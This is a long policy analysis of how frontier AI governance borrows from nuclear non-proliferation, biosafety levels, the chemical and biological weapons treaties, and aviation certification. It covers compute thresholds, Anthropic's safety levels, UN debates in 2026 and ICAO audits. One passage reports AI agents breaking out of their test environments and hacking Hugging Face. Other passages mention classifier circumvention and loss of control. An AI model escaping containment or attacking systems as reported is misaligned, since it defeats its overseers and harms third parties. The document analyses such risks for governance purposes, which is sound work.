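Other researchers have borrowed the NPT's exchange of promises as well as the inspections. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips to countries that did not join. This is closer to the NPT than OpenAI's proposal was, because a country without AI companies would share in the benefits by joining.

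### How many chips would inspectors have to find?

Suppose an agency wants to know about every training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. A run that size would take roughly 32,000 chips if it lasted 90 days. A chip of the kind common in 2023 and 2024 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10^14. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, each chip therefore contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

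Each such chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, so the whole run needs about 45 megawatts. Few organisations could buy that many chips, and a site that uses so much electricity is hard to hide. In these two respects, the comparison with an enrichment plant is sound.

But developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could reach the same capability with about 5,400 chips and under 8 megawatts after one year, and with about 900 chips after two. Faster chips would lower the numbers further. Critics have long said that a skilled bomb designer needs less than the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium, but they don't claim that the amount needed is falling at a similar rate.

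A fixed threshold has already begun to miss important models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually overestimated the amount, which suggests an agency could not rely on estimates from public information.

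The agency could keep lowering its threshold, but then it would have to watch many more places. Brundage thinks inspectors could feasibly follow the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, since each takes billions of dollars of investment, but that the top hundred would be much harder and the top thousand harder still. The agency could instead count a company's whole stock of chips and ignore the size of single runs. Kaplan still describes computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the leading developers would probably remain easy to find. Counting chips would therefore help the agency oversee what those developers might build next, but it would help much less with everyone else who could by then reproduce last year's most dangerous model.

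### What critics say, and how far the replies go

The most damaging difference from uranium is that people can copy a trained model. If a thief takes 8 kg of plutonium, the accounts show that 8 kg is missing, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Afina and Lewis thought this would make AI difficult or impossible to contain, especially as more developers published their models for anyone to download. Sastry and colleagues concede that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel, and that chips, which are not radioactive, are harder to detect than uranium.

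Checking chips is useful before and during training, and inspectors can help protect weights that a company wants to keep secret. Once the weights are public, though, anyone can run the model with far fewer chips than it took to train. The IAEA has never had to deal with this problem. Physicists have understood for decades, in outline, how to build a bomb, but that knowledge is of little use without plutonium or enriched uranium.

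Critics also question whether the supply of chips can be controlled. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese firms may in time learn to make equally good ones. Brundage's point about TSMC and ASML may therefore not hold indefinitely. But the smuggling is weaker evidence than it looks, because it took place without the kind of register advocates want and so mostly shows what happens when nobody tracks chips after their first sale.

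AI also has far more uses than nuclear technology. The guest commentary in AI Frontiers notes that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, whereas AI is useful in almost every industry. Nuclear technology has mixed uses too, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or material for bombs, but an inspector can tell the two apart by measuring the uranium. Most reactor fuel contains 3% to 5% uranium-235, and weapons material about 90%. No similar number separates a model for designing medicines from one that would help someone make a toxin, and the same model may do both. Hickey's study, one of those in Hatz's review, recommends working on this problem so that future inspectors could tell permitted systems from restricted ones.

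The same commentary argues that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, are all-or-nothing. Even one crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, while a slightly better AI model is only slightly more useful. This makes it harder to say what an AI agency would be trying to prevent. The commentary concedes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven.

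Several of the studies Hatz reviewed object that private companies lead in AI, whereas governments ran the first nuclear programmes. This seems to me a less serious problem.

Private utilities own many of the reactors in Japan and the United States. The IAEA deals with these companies through their governments, which can require them to admit inspectors. An AI agency could work the same way if governments were willing.

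Whether governments are willing to accept such oversight depends on how they see the danger. After Hiroshima, nobody needed to argue that nuclear weapons were destructive. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI, and that fear of one was drawing attention away from harms people were already suffering. Brundage replies that the world agrees on more than it seems to, since hardly anyone wants AI to escape control or to make biological weapons easy to build. Governments could negotiate minimum standards on these points and have an agency audit everyone with very large amounts of computing power.

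Brundage also acknowledges limits to what an agency could do. He wrote while Iran was being bombed, even though, in his view, no one really doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about the country's nuclear programme. Inspectors can establish how much uranium a country has enriched, but they have more trouble finding out whether its leaders have decided to build a bomb, which Brundage calls the "last mile" problem. An AI inspector might likewise confirm the size of a data centre without learning that the company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed down research.

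Overseers of AI might also have much less time to act. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a weapon, so that other governments would have time to respond. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or minutes, though nobody knows. He suggests that trusted AI auditors might eventually monitor for such changes at that speed.

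### Uses of the comparison that need no agency

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed how scholars use the nuclear comparison. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions to give advice about AI, and found 43 studies. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of those stress its limits. Several recommend combining features of different institutions. Her main finding is that the comparison has uses besides supplying a template, and that these remain valid despite the differences between the two technologies.

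Some scholars apply concepts from nuclear strategy to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power refrains from seizing a decisive lead in AI because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. Stafford and colleagues combined models of arms races and patent races, and found that spending on safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

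Others look for mistakes to avoid. Toby Ord studied the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and found that it had failed to keep out Soviet spies. He concluded that an AI developer should not hope to protect its lead through secrecy and so put off safety work until just before it builds a very powerful system. Rivals would probably be close behind, leaving little time for that work.

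The history also makes drastic proposals easier to discuss, because serious people proposed in the 1940s that countries hand their most powerful technology to an international body. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive that idea for AI, though they admit that it would require states to give up much of their sovereignty and has no modern precedent. Other studies draw on the regulation of nuclear power stations to propose national rules for AI, including the principle that a developer must show that its risks stay below a set level.

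Hatz makes a good case that critics have often attacked only one use of the comparison. But she left out work that made no recommendations or did not engage closely enough with a nuclear case, so her sample leans towards people who found the comparison worth pursuing. Her finding also makes it harder to tell when someone is borrowing from nuclear rules, because an official who mentions the atomic bomb may want an inspectorate or may only want the audience to take the subject seriously.

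### The return to the United Nations in 2026

By September 2026, the danger was no longer wholly hypothetical. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In the General Assembly debate that September, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, up from five in 2022.

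Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general, wanted governments to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons, AFP reported in *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). In a longer account by the Lithuanian outlet Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she urged the United States and China to reach an agreement but did not describe an institution. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once headed the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, cited both nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as precedents.

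Governments came closest to proposing an agency on 21 September, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Finland and Norway led the call, and 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission had signed it at its launch. They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. The IAEA also sets standards and verifies, but the leaders did not name it, and they could have arrived at such general functions without any precedent. They did not say who would inspect what, or what would happen to a country that refused.

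The signatories included South Africa, which dismantled its own nuclear weapons, and Kazakhstan, which gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory. None of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT had signed at the launch. Without the United States and China, an institution could still set standards and test models that companies offered, but it could not inspect most of the data centres that matter.

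President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Security Council that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance. The Center on International Cooperation describes China as taking the opposite position there. In 1946 the United States, then the leading nuclear power, had proposed international control of nuclear technology, which the Soviet Union rejected. In 2026, as the leading AI power, the United States rejected international control of AI, although it did reach a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents.

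Altman also addressed the Security Council, on 23 September. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him recalling times when rival countries "come together for shared interests" in the face of a powerful new technology. He asked for less than the inspecting authority proposed in 2023. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closer to the language of nuclear safeguards, proposing evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier AI.

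Some campaigners did not want to wait for an international body. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' calls but demanded that every country immediately license AI companies itself and shut out those that could not meet basic safety requirements. In November governments issued another text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which accepts that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

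No state is known to have put forward a design for an AI agency by early December 2026. Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and by August 1955 the United States had sent a draft statute to other governments. More than three years after OpenAI proposed an agency for AI, nobody has produced an equivalent draft for governments to debate.

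## What did AI safety rules take from biosafety and the bans on biological weapons?

The plans for an AI agency on the nuclear model were not carried out, but within months one AI company had borrowed from biology. In September 2023 Anthropic published a safety policy with graded levels, loosely modelled on the containment levels of biological laboratories. Companies and governments also appealed to the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Laboratory rules let people handle dangerous organisms if they take suitable precautions, whereas the treaties forbid making weapons no matter how careful the maker is.

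### The four biosafety levels

A biosafety level is one of four grades of laboratory containment, matched to the danger of the organism and the work. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below. In the United States, the levels come from a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first published in 1984.

| Level | Typical organism | Main precautions |
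|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Open benches, handwashing, no food |
| 2 | *Salmonella*, hepatitis B virus | Restricted access, and ventilated cabinets for work that could release droplets |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards, cabinets for all open work |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or suits with their own air supply, filtered exhaust, a shower on leaving |

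The level depends partly on how easily the organism infects people, whether it spreads through the air, how ill it makes them, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. It also depends on the work, so a hospital can test blood for HIV at level 2, but a laboratory that grows the virus in very large volumes should work at level 3. Strictly, the levels apply to laboratories and a separate scale of four risk groups classifies the organisms, although people often speak of "a level 4 virus". The scientist in charge assesses the risk, and at many institutions a biosafety committee reviews the assessment.

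The American manual is only advice, and how strictly it is enforced depends on the organism and on who funds the research. The NIH makes its own guidelines on genetic engineering a condition of its grants. For several dozen especially dangerous organisms and toxins, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, federal law requires laboratories to register, admit inspectors and have their staff pass security checks. But a privately funded American laboratory working on a pathogen outside that list is subject to little beyond ordinary workplace-safety law. Britain is stricter, since its Health and Safety Executive can prosecute a laboratory for inadequate containment.

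### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy named the American biosafety levels as its model. AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) covered systems that could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little more useful help than a search engine. ASL-3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model.

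This is a clear case of grafting, because when Anthropic first designed the policy, it named the precedent and copied a distinctive feature of it, numbered grades that each carry a package of precautions. The copy was inexact, because the AI levels of 2023 described models, while biosafety levels describe laboratories. A revision in October 2024 brought the scheme closer to the original by using "capability thresholds" to describe what a model could do and AI Safety Levels to describe the protections around it.

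Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), one trigger for ASL-3 was a model's ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic had to apply two sets of protections.

The deployment protections limit what users can get out of the model. Separate AI classifiers screen prompts and answers and block a narrow range of material on these weapons, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around them. The security protections cover the model's weights and are the part of the policy most like a laboratory's sealed doors. For instance, two people must approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data make such a large file slow to copy. Other developers have similar measures. *Technical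 Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a paper from the British research institute GovAI, adds two that act on the model itself, which are filtering dangerous material out of the training data and further training to change how the model responds.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it did. In a small trial, graders gave plans for acquiring a biological weapon an average score of 63% when the writers had the model's help and 25% when they had only the internet.

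At that time the policy was still a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Anthropic (2026) rewrote it in February 2026, saying that two years of experience had shown its shortcomings as well as its benefits. Version 3.0 dropped the unconditional promise and separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* judged it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow in practice. That may be right, but it departs from biosafety, where a laboratory must contain Ebola virus even if a rival laboratory does not.

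Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, is built around a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for safety work, and regular Risk Reports. The AI Safety Levels now have an appendix of notes. According to Anthropic's changelog, an April update allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders who choose part of the company's board, to request external review of the reports and approve the reviewers.

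Although the levels appear in an appendix, they were influential outside the company. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and says that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, compares 12 company policies. The elements they share include thresholds at which a capability would pose a severe risk and require new protections. The companies therefore adopted the idea of tying precautions to danger, but each set its own thresholds.

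### The treaties against biological and chemical weapons

Two treaties and a UN Security Council resolution make up most of the international law on these weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, soon after a Pakistani scientist's black market in nuclear technology was exposed. It did so because the treaties dealt mainly with states and some states had not joined them.

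| Instrument | What it requires | Whom it binds | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Never develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological weapons; destroy existing ones; prohibit them at home | Its members, nearly all states | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Never develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons; declare and destroy existing ones; punish violations at home | Its 193 members | Yes, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague |
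| Resolution 1540 | Give no support to non-state groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons; outlaw their efforts; guard related materials and control their export | Every UN member | None, though a committee reviews governments' reports |

The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. It doesn't list specific germs. A vaccine maker may therefore grow the anthrax bacterium, but an army may not fill a shell with it. The wording also covers organisms and methods that nobody had thought of when the treaty opened for signature in 1972, so a biological weapon designed with an AI model would be illegal too.

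But a rule about purposes is difficult to check, and the convention's members have never agreed on how to do it. The Soviet Union, one of the three states responsible for looking after the treaty, ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no inspector had the right to visit the site. Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have created inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching violators. The convention now has a support office with a handful of staff.

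Chemical weapons inspectors have had more success. They monitored the destruction of all the stockpiles that members declared, which ended when the United States destroyed the last of its own in 2023, and they regularly visit chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by their danger and ordinary uses, with stricter rules for the more dangerous ones. AI regulators could use the treaty as a precedent for combining a ban, grades of danger and inspections, but advocates of frontier AI rules have cited the International Atomic Energy Agency far more often.

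### Why this was the easiest norm to use

No government claims a right to biological weapons, so a rule that AI should not help people make them adds very little that is new. Unlike most other rules proposed for frontier AI by comparison with older ones, it meets Acharya's narrow definition of grafting, because hardly anyone disputes that a ban on spreading plague also applies to people who use a chatbot to do it.

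Other AI risks have no equivalent to the ban on biological weapons. Governments condemn many cyberattacks but also carry them out. No treaty deals with an AI system that escapes its developer's control, and experts still disagree about how likely this is. A released pathogen, by contrast, causes the kind of direct bodily harm that Keck and Sikkink found successful campaigns focused on.

Politicians found the link between AI and biological weapons useful. In April 2024 four American senators (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent) proposed federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Reed's office, limits the plan to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. This left out bias, jobs and misinformation, on which the parties disagree. A month later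 ministers in Seoul agreed a statement that cites the biological and chemical weapons conventions and UN Security Council Resolution 1540.

The norm is harder to turn into duties for an AI company. The national laws that put the conventions into effect mostly punish people who intend to make or supply a weapon, and a company that releases a general-purpose model has no such intention. Resolution 1540 requires controls on weapons-related technology, but it defines that technology by reference to treaties and lists of controlled goods, so a government would first have to put AI models on such a list. The resolution gives governments a reason to act against careless developers, but it does not define carelessness.

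The ban also depends on purpose, which a model usually cannot check. A question about how to keep a virus stable in the air may come from a terrorist or from someone designing hospital ventilation. The convention protects the exchange of knowledge for peaceful uses, and developing countries have long complained that rich ones restrict this exchange too much. Developers that block whole topics risk drawing the same complaint. If they exempt approved scientists, they have to decide whose institutions to trust.

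### Asilomar, where scientists restrained themselves

The history of the graded levels appeals to people who want scientists to act before governments do. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to ones in the human gut. Colleagues were alarmed, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter that asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until they understood the dangers better. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

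About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match containment to the estimated risk of each experiment and to postpone a few of the most dangerous. They also recommended using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that a leak would do less harm. The NIH turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976, with four levels of physical containment. It relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

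Historians have judged the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA less favourably than the scientists who attended it. Susan Wright, Sheldon Krimsky and others point out that the organisers, all scientists, kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. This left a technical question about preventing leaks, which specialists could claim to answer alone. Journalists and a few lawyers attended, but almost nobody represented the public or the technicians who would face the most danger. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted some of the research in 1976 and had a panel of residents review it before allowing it under local rules.

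Leaving weapons out of the Asilomar meeting looks especially unfortunate in retrospect. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month later. At the time, the Soviet Union, which had sent scientists to Asilomar, was setting up a secret programme to use the new genetics in weapons, and voluntary containment could not stop a government set on making such weapons.

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought many AI researchers to Asilomar, the same conference centre the biologists had used, to agree on principles for AI. Its pause letter of March 2023 cited human cloning and research that makes pathogens more dangerous as examples of work that society had held back. No leading developer paused in response. Berg's letter had gone to a small profession that depended largely on public grants and had no products to sell. Genentech, the first important company to use the new methods,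 was founded a year after the Asilomar meeting. By 2023 the AI companies were already competing for customers, and none could be sure that its rivals would pause too.

### Can a model have a hazard level?

Microbiologists usually know a good deal about a pathogen before they decide how to contain it. Doctors had seen Ebola kill people before any laboratory set up permanent rules for storing it. An AI developer tests what a model can do after training it, when the weights already exist and need protection. Biologists face a similar problem with a new virus, and they start by assuming that it behaves like its relatives. In early 2020, laboratories generally grew the new coronavirus at biosafety level 3, partly because of what they knew about SARS. Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 before it was certain of the danger followed the same logic.

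The result of a test also depends heavily on what the testers measure. Opus 4 more than doubled people's scores on a written plan. But in the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks resembling steps in making a virus. Only about 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, against 7% of those with only the internet. Those models are well behind the ones available now, so the trial is weak evidence about the danger today. It still shows that a model could be assigned different safety levels depending on whether its developer tested plans or practical work. A model's abilities can also grow after testing, when users give it new tools or find better ways to instruct it.

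Containment also means something different for an AI model than for Ebola virus in a laboratory, because the company wants millions of people to use the model. Strong security can keep the weights inside the company, but preventing harmful answers to users depends on filters. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can remove the filters.

The most serious difference is that AI developers write their own safety levels. An American laboratory may assess its own work, but it does so against levels set by the CDC and the NIH. Anthropic can revise its own standard, and on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3, it narrowed the security requirements so that they no longer covered the most sophisticated insiders. The company may have had sound technical reasons, but a laboratory director could not change the level 3 requirements before starting work on a dangerous sample.

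California's SB 53 only partly solves this problem, because it requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks but lets them choose the thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management, and adapted practices from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Such outside assessments make weak policies easier to spot, but companies can ignore them. On 16 September 2026 a coalition of campaign groups sent the US Senate a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), demanding that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards and that independent audits be mandatory.

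### The hazard scale proposed in November 2026

Two months later, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that the US government do this by having federal agencies set AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The document names no author, organisation or sponsor, so it is unclear how much political support it has or whether it came from a member of Congress, a campaign group or someone else. Its appeals to courage and to protecting Americans sound like a politician's, but that is weak evidence.

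The proposal gives the job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies. After testing the levels against real incidents, they would have to publish them within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, and check safeguards during development. Military contractors that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil penalties.

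It names two models for the scale, the CDC's biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities. They are numbered in opposite directions, with the greatest danger at level 4 in biology and category 1 in nuclear facilities. The department sorts its facilities mainly by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the harm from an accident could spread, both of which engineers can calculate before a building opens. The biosafety levels rely more on expert judgement, which makes them the more realistic precedent for AI, because no one can yet calculate a model's hazard from its size or design.

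*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* exaggerates how firmly the government controls pathogens. It claims that America does not let companies decide how to handle deadly pathogens, which is true of those on the federal list but much less true of the rest. If AI rules copied biosafety faithfully, companies would therefore get a good manual, but many of them would not be legally required to follow it. The proposal would make up for that weakness with embedded examiners, an idea it takes from banking and nuclear power.

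The proposal leaves the agencies to decide how many levels there should be, which test results would put a model on each, and whether a company would have to stop if it could not meet the requirements. They would have little precedent for loss of control, because microbes and plutonium do not try to evade containment. Six months is also short compared with the time biosafety rules took. The CDC introduced ascending levels of containment in 1974, and the full manual followed ten years later, even though microbiologists had studied many of the organisms for decades.

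## Could countries be certified for AI safety as they are for aviation?

If the United States adopted a hazard scale for AI, it would still have to decide how to treat models from countries without one. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem since the 1940s. An airliner designed in Brazil can carry passengers from Mexico to Texas because each government has some reason to trust the others' inspectors.

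Shortly before the Bletchley summit, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed copying this arrangement. An international body would check whether each country supervises its AI companies properly, and other countries would restrict trade in AI with any country that failed the check. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, and most of the others were academics or think-tank researchers.

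### How a regulator approves an aircraft

Type certification is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design before aircraft of that design may carry passengers. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants this approval. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the maker first briefs the agency on the design and applies for a certificate. The agency then sets the "certification basis", the rules that the design has to meet. If the design has a feature that existing rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

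The maker next drafts a plan for showing compliance with each rule by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. Once the FAA has agreed to the plans, the maker supplies engineering data and safety assessments and flies the aircraft. FAA inspectors check that the prototype matches the design and oversee the official flight tests. If everything complies, the agency issues the type certificate. It separately examines the factory to check that the maker can build the design the same way every time. Certifying a completely new type takes between five and nine years.

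Most of the evidence for an aircraft's certification comes from the company that wants the certificate. The FAA's certification service has about 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists to cover nearly every civil aircraft, engine and propeller in the country. Federal law lets the agency delegate some of its work to approved organisations, including manufacturers, whose employees make checks on its behalf. The FAA says that it has never let companies certify their own aircraft, and that delegation, which dates from the 1920s, has helped the industry grow.

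### The 737 MAX

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received approval in March 2017. The MAX was a new version of an older 737, so the FAA issued an amended certificate, which let Boeing and the FAA concentrate on what had changed. Larger engines had altered how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input. A MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a false reading from a single sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS.

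FAA experts flew the aircraft with MCAS during certification, as the agency points out, but Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, and the agency had left much of the detailed safety review to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that Boeing had scattered information about MCAS across so many documents and teams that FAA staff could hardly have seen what it would do. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

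In 2022 the FAA required manufacturers to report and investigate any interference with their employees who work on the agency's behalf. A group of experts, whose review Congress had ordered, gave Boeing and the FAA 53 more recommendations in February 2024, a month after a panel blew out of the side of a MAX in flight.

Delegation can work only if the regulator understands the product well enough to know which parts it must check itself. An AI regulator would probably start in a weaker position than the FAA, because AI companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models. It would also have to review many amended designs, since developers often release a model as an update to an earlier one. If it checked only the changes, it could miss their effect on the rest of the model.

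### Standards and audits from Montreal

Fifty-two governments spent about a month in Chicago in late 1944 negotiating the treaty that is still the basis of international aviation. The Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency in Montreal with 193 members. ICAO sets minimum standards for things like pilots' licences and the airworthiness of aircraft, and members recognise one another's certificates if these standards are met. ICAO does not certify aircraft itself. It also cannot shut down a route or close a country's airspace, according to Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021).

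The FAA calls these standards "presumptively binding" on ICAO's members, while the Chinese legal scholar Jianyun Huang writes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that expert bodies like ICAO "can recommend but cannot compel". Both descriptions are defensible, because a government that departs from a standard must notify ICAO, and other governments can see the difference, but ICAO cannot punish it.

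ICAO also audits its members' aviation authorities, leaving those authorities to oversee airlines and manufacturers. Its auditors work through a standard list of questions on subjects such as laws, staff, licensing and inspections. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. If the auditors find that a government is letting someone operate below minimum standards, putting international flights at immediate risk, they declare a "significant safety concern" and inform every member.

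By January 2025 ICAO had audited or otherwise assessed 187 countries in this way. The results are mediocre for an industry with such a good safety record. ICAO reported an average score of 67.71% at the end of 2024, with nine significant safety concerns in six countries still unresolved. Countries scored lowest on resolving known safety problems, averaging 57%. They also scored poorly on surveillance and on employing qualified staff, at about 63% each.

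The programme is also slow. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 audits and related activities in 2025, along with seven postponements. At that pace ICAO would need more than nine years to cover the 187 countries, although it picks the riskier ones first and collects information between visits. An AI body working at this pace would be checking whether a country had properly supervised models that were no longer in use.

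### How one country's market enforces the standards

ICAO's standards have force mainly because large countries restrict airlines based in countries that do not meet them. The United States began assessing other countries' aviation authorities after a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990. The FAA sends a team to assess an authority against ICAO's standards, not the stricter American ones, then publishes a rating for the country. Airlines from a Category 1 country may apply to start flights to the United States. If the country's rating falls to Category 2, its airlines can keep their existing flights but cannot add any.

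Mexico lost its Category 1 rating in May 2021. The downgrade also barred American airlines from selling tickets under their own names on Mexican-operated flights, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021). Mexican airlines' share of the US-Mexico market fell from 32% before the downgrade to about 27% in the first half of 2023, according to Argus Media's *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023). Some of that loss may have had other causes, since travel was recovering from the pandemic, but being unable to add flights made it hard for Mexican airlines to share in the recovery.

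The FAA sent experts to help and restored the rating in September 2023, after 28 months. Travel Weekly's *FAA restores top safety rating for Mexico's civil aviation* reported that the agency never published the details of what had been wrong. The improvement may not have lasted, since a new American audit found 21 problems in October 2026. Mexico keeps Category 1 for now, but a final ruling is expected in February 2027, according to El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026).

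In a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022), the FAA says that two-thirds of the authorities it first assessed had deficiencies, but that 90% of rated countries were in Category 1 by 2022. It presents these figures as broad evidence that the programme works. They somewhat overstate its success, because a country that gave up on the American market could drop out of the count. The FAA removes countries from the list if their airlines have no flights or ticket-sharing arrangements with the United States and their authorities have little contact with the agency. Still, Mexico spent more than two years fixing its oversight to get its rating back, and it is hard to imagine a critical ICAO report alone having the same effect.

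### The International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would cover all AI except systems that governments build for military, intelligence or similarly sensitive purposes. They excluded those systems on the grounds that companies do most frontier research and that arms control is slow.

The IAIO would write minimum standards together with national regulators. Under one suggested scheme, each country would require three kinds of licence. The first would cover any model trained with more than about 10^24 operations, and the developer would have to tell its regulator about the data, the hardware and the expected risks before training began. The second would cover companies that trained such models, and would depend on their security and past compliance. The third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips,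 which could not rent those chips to unlicensed developers.

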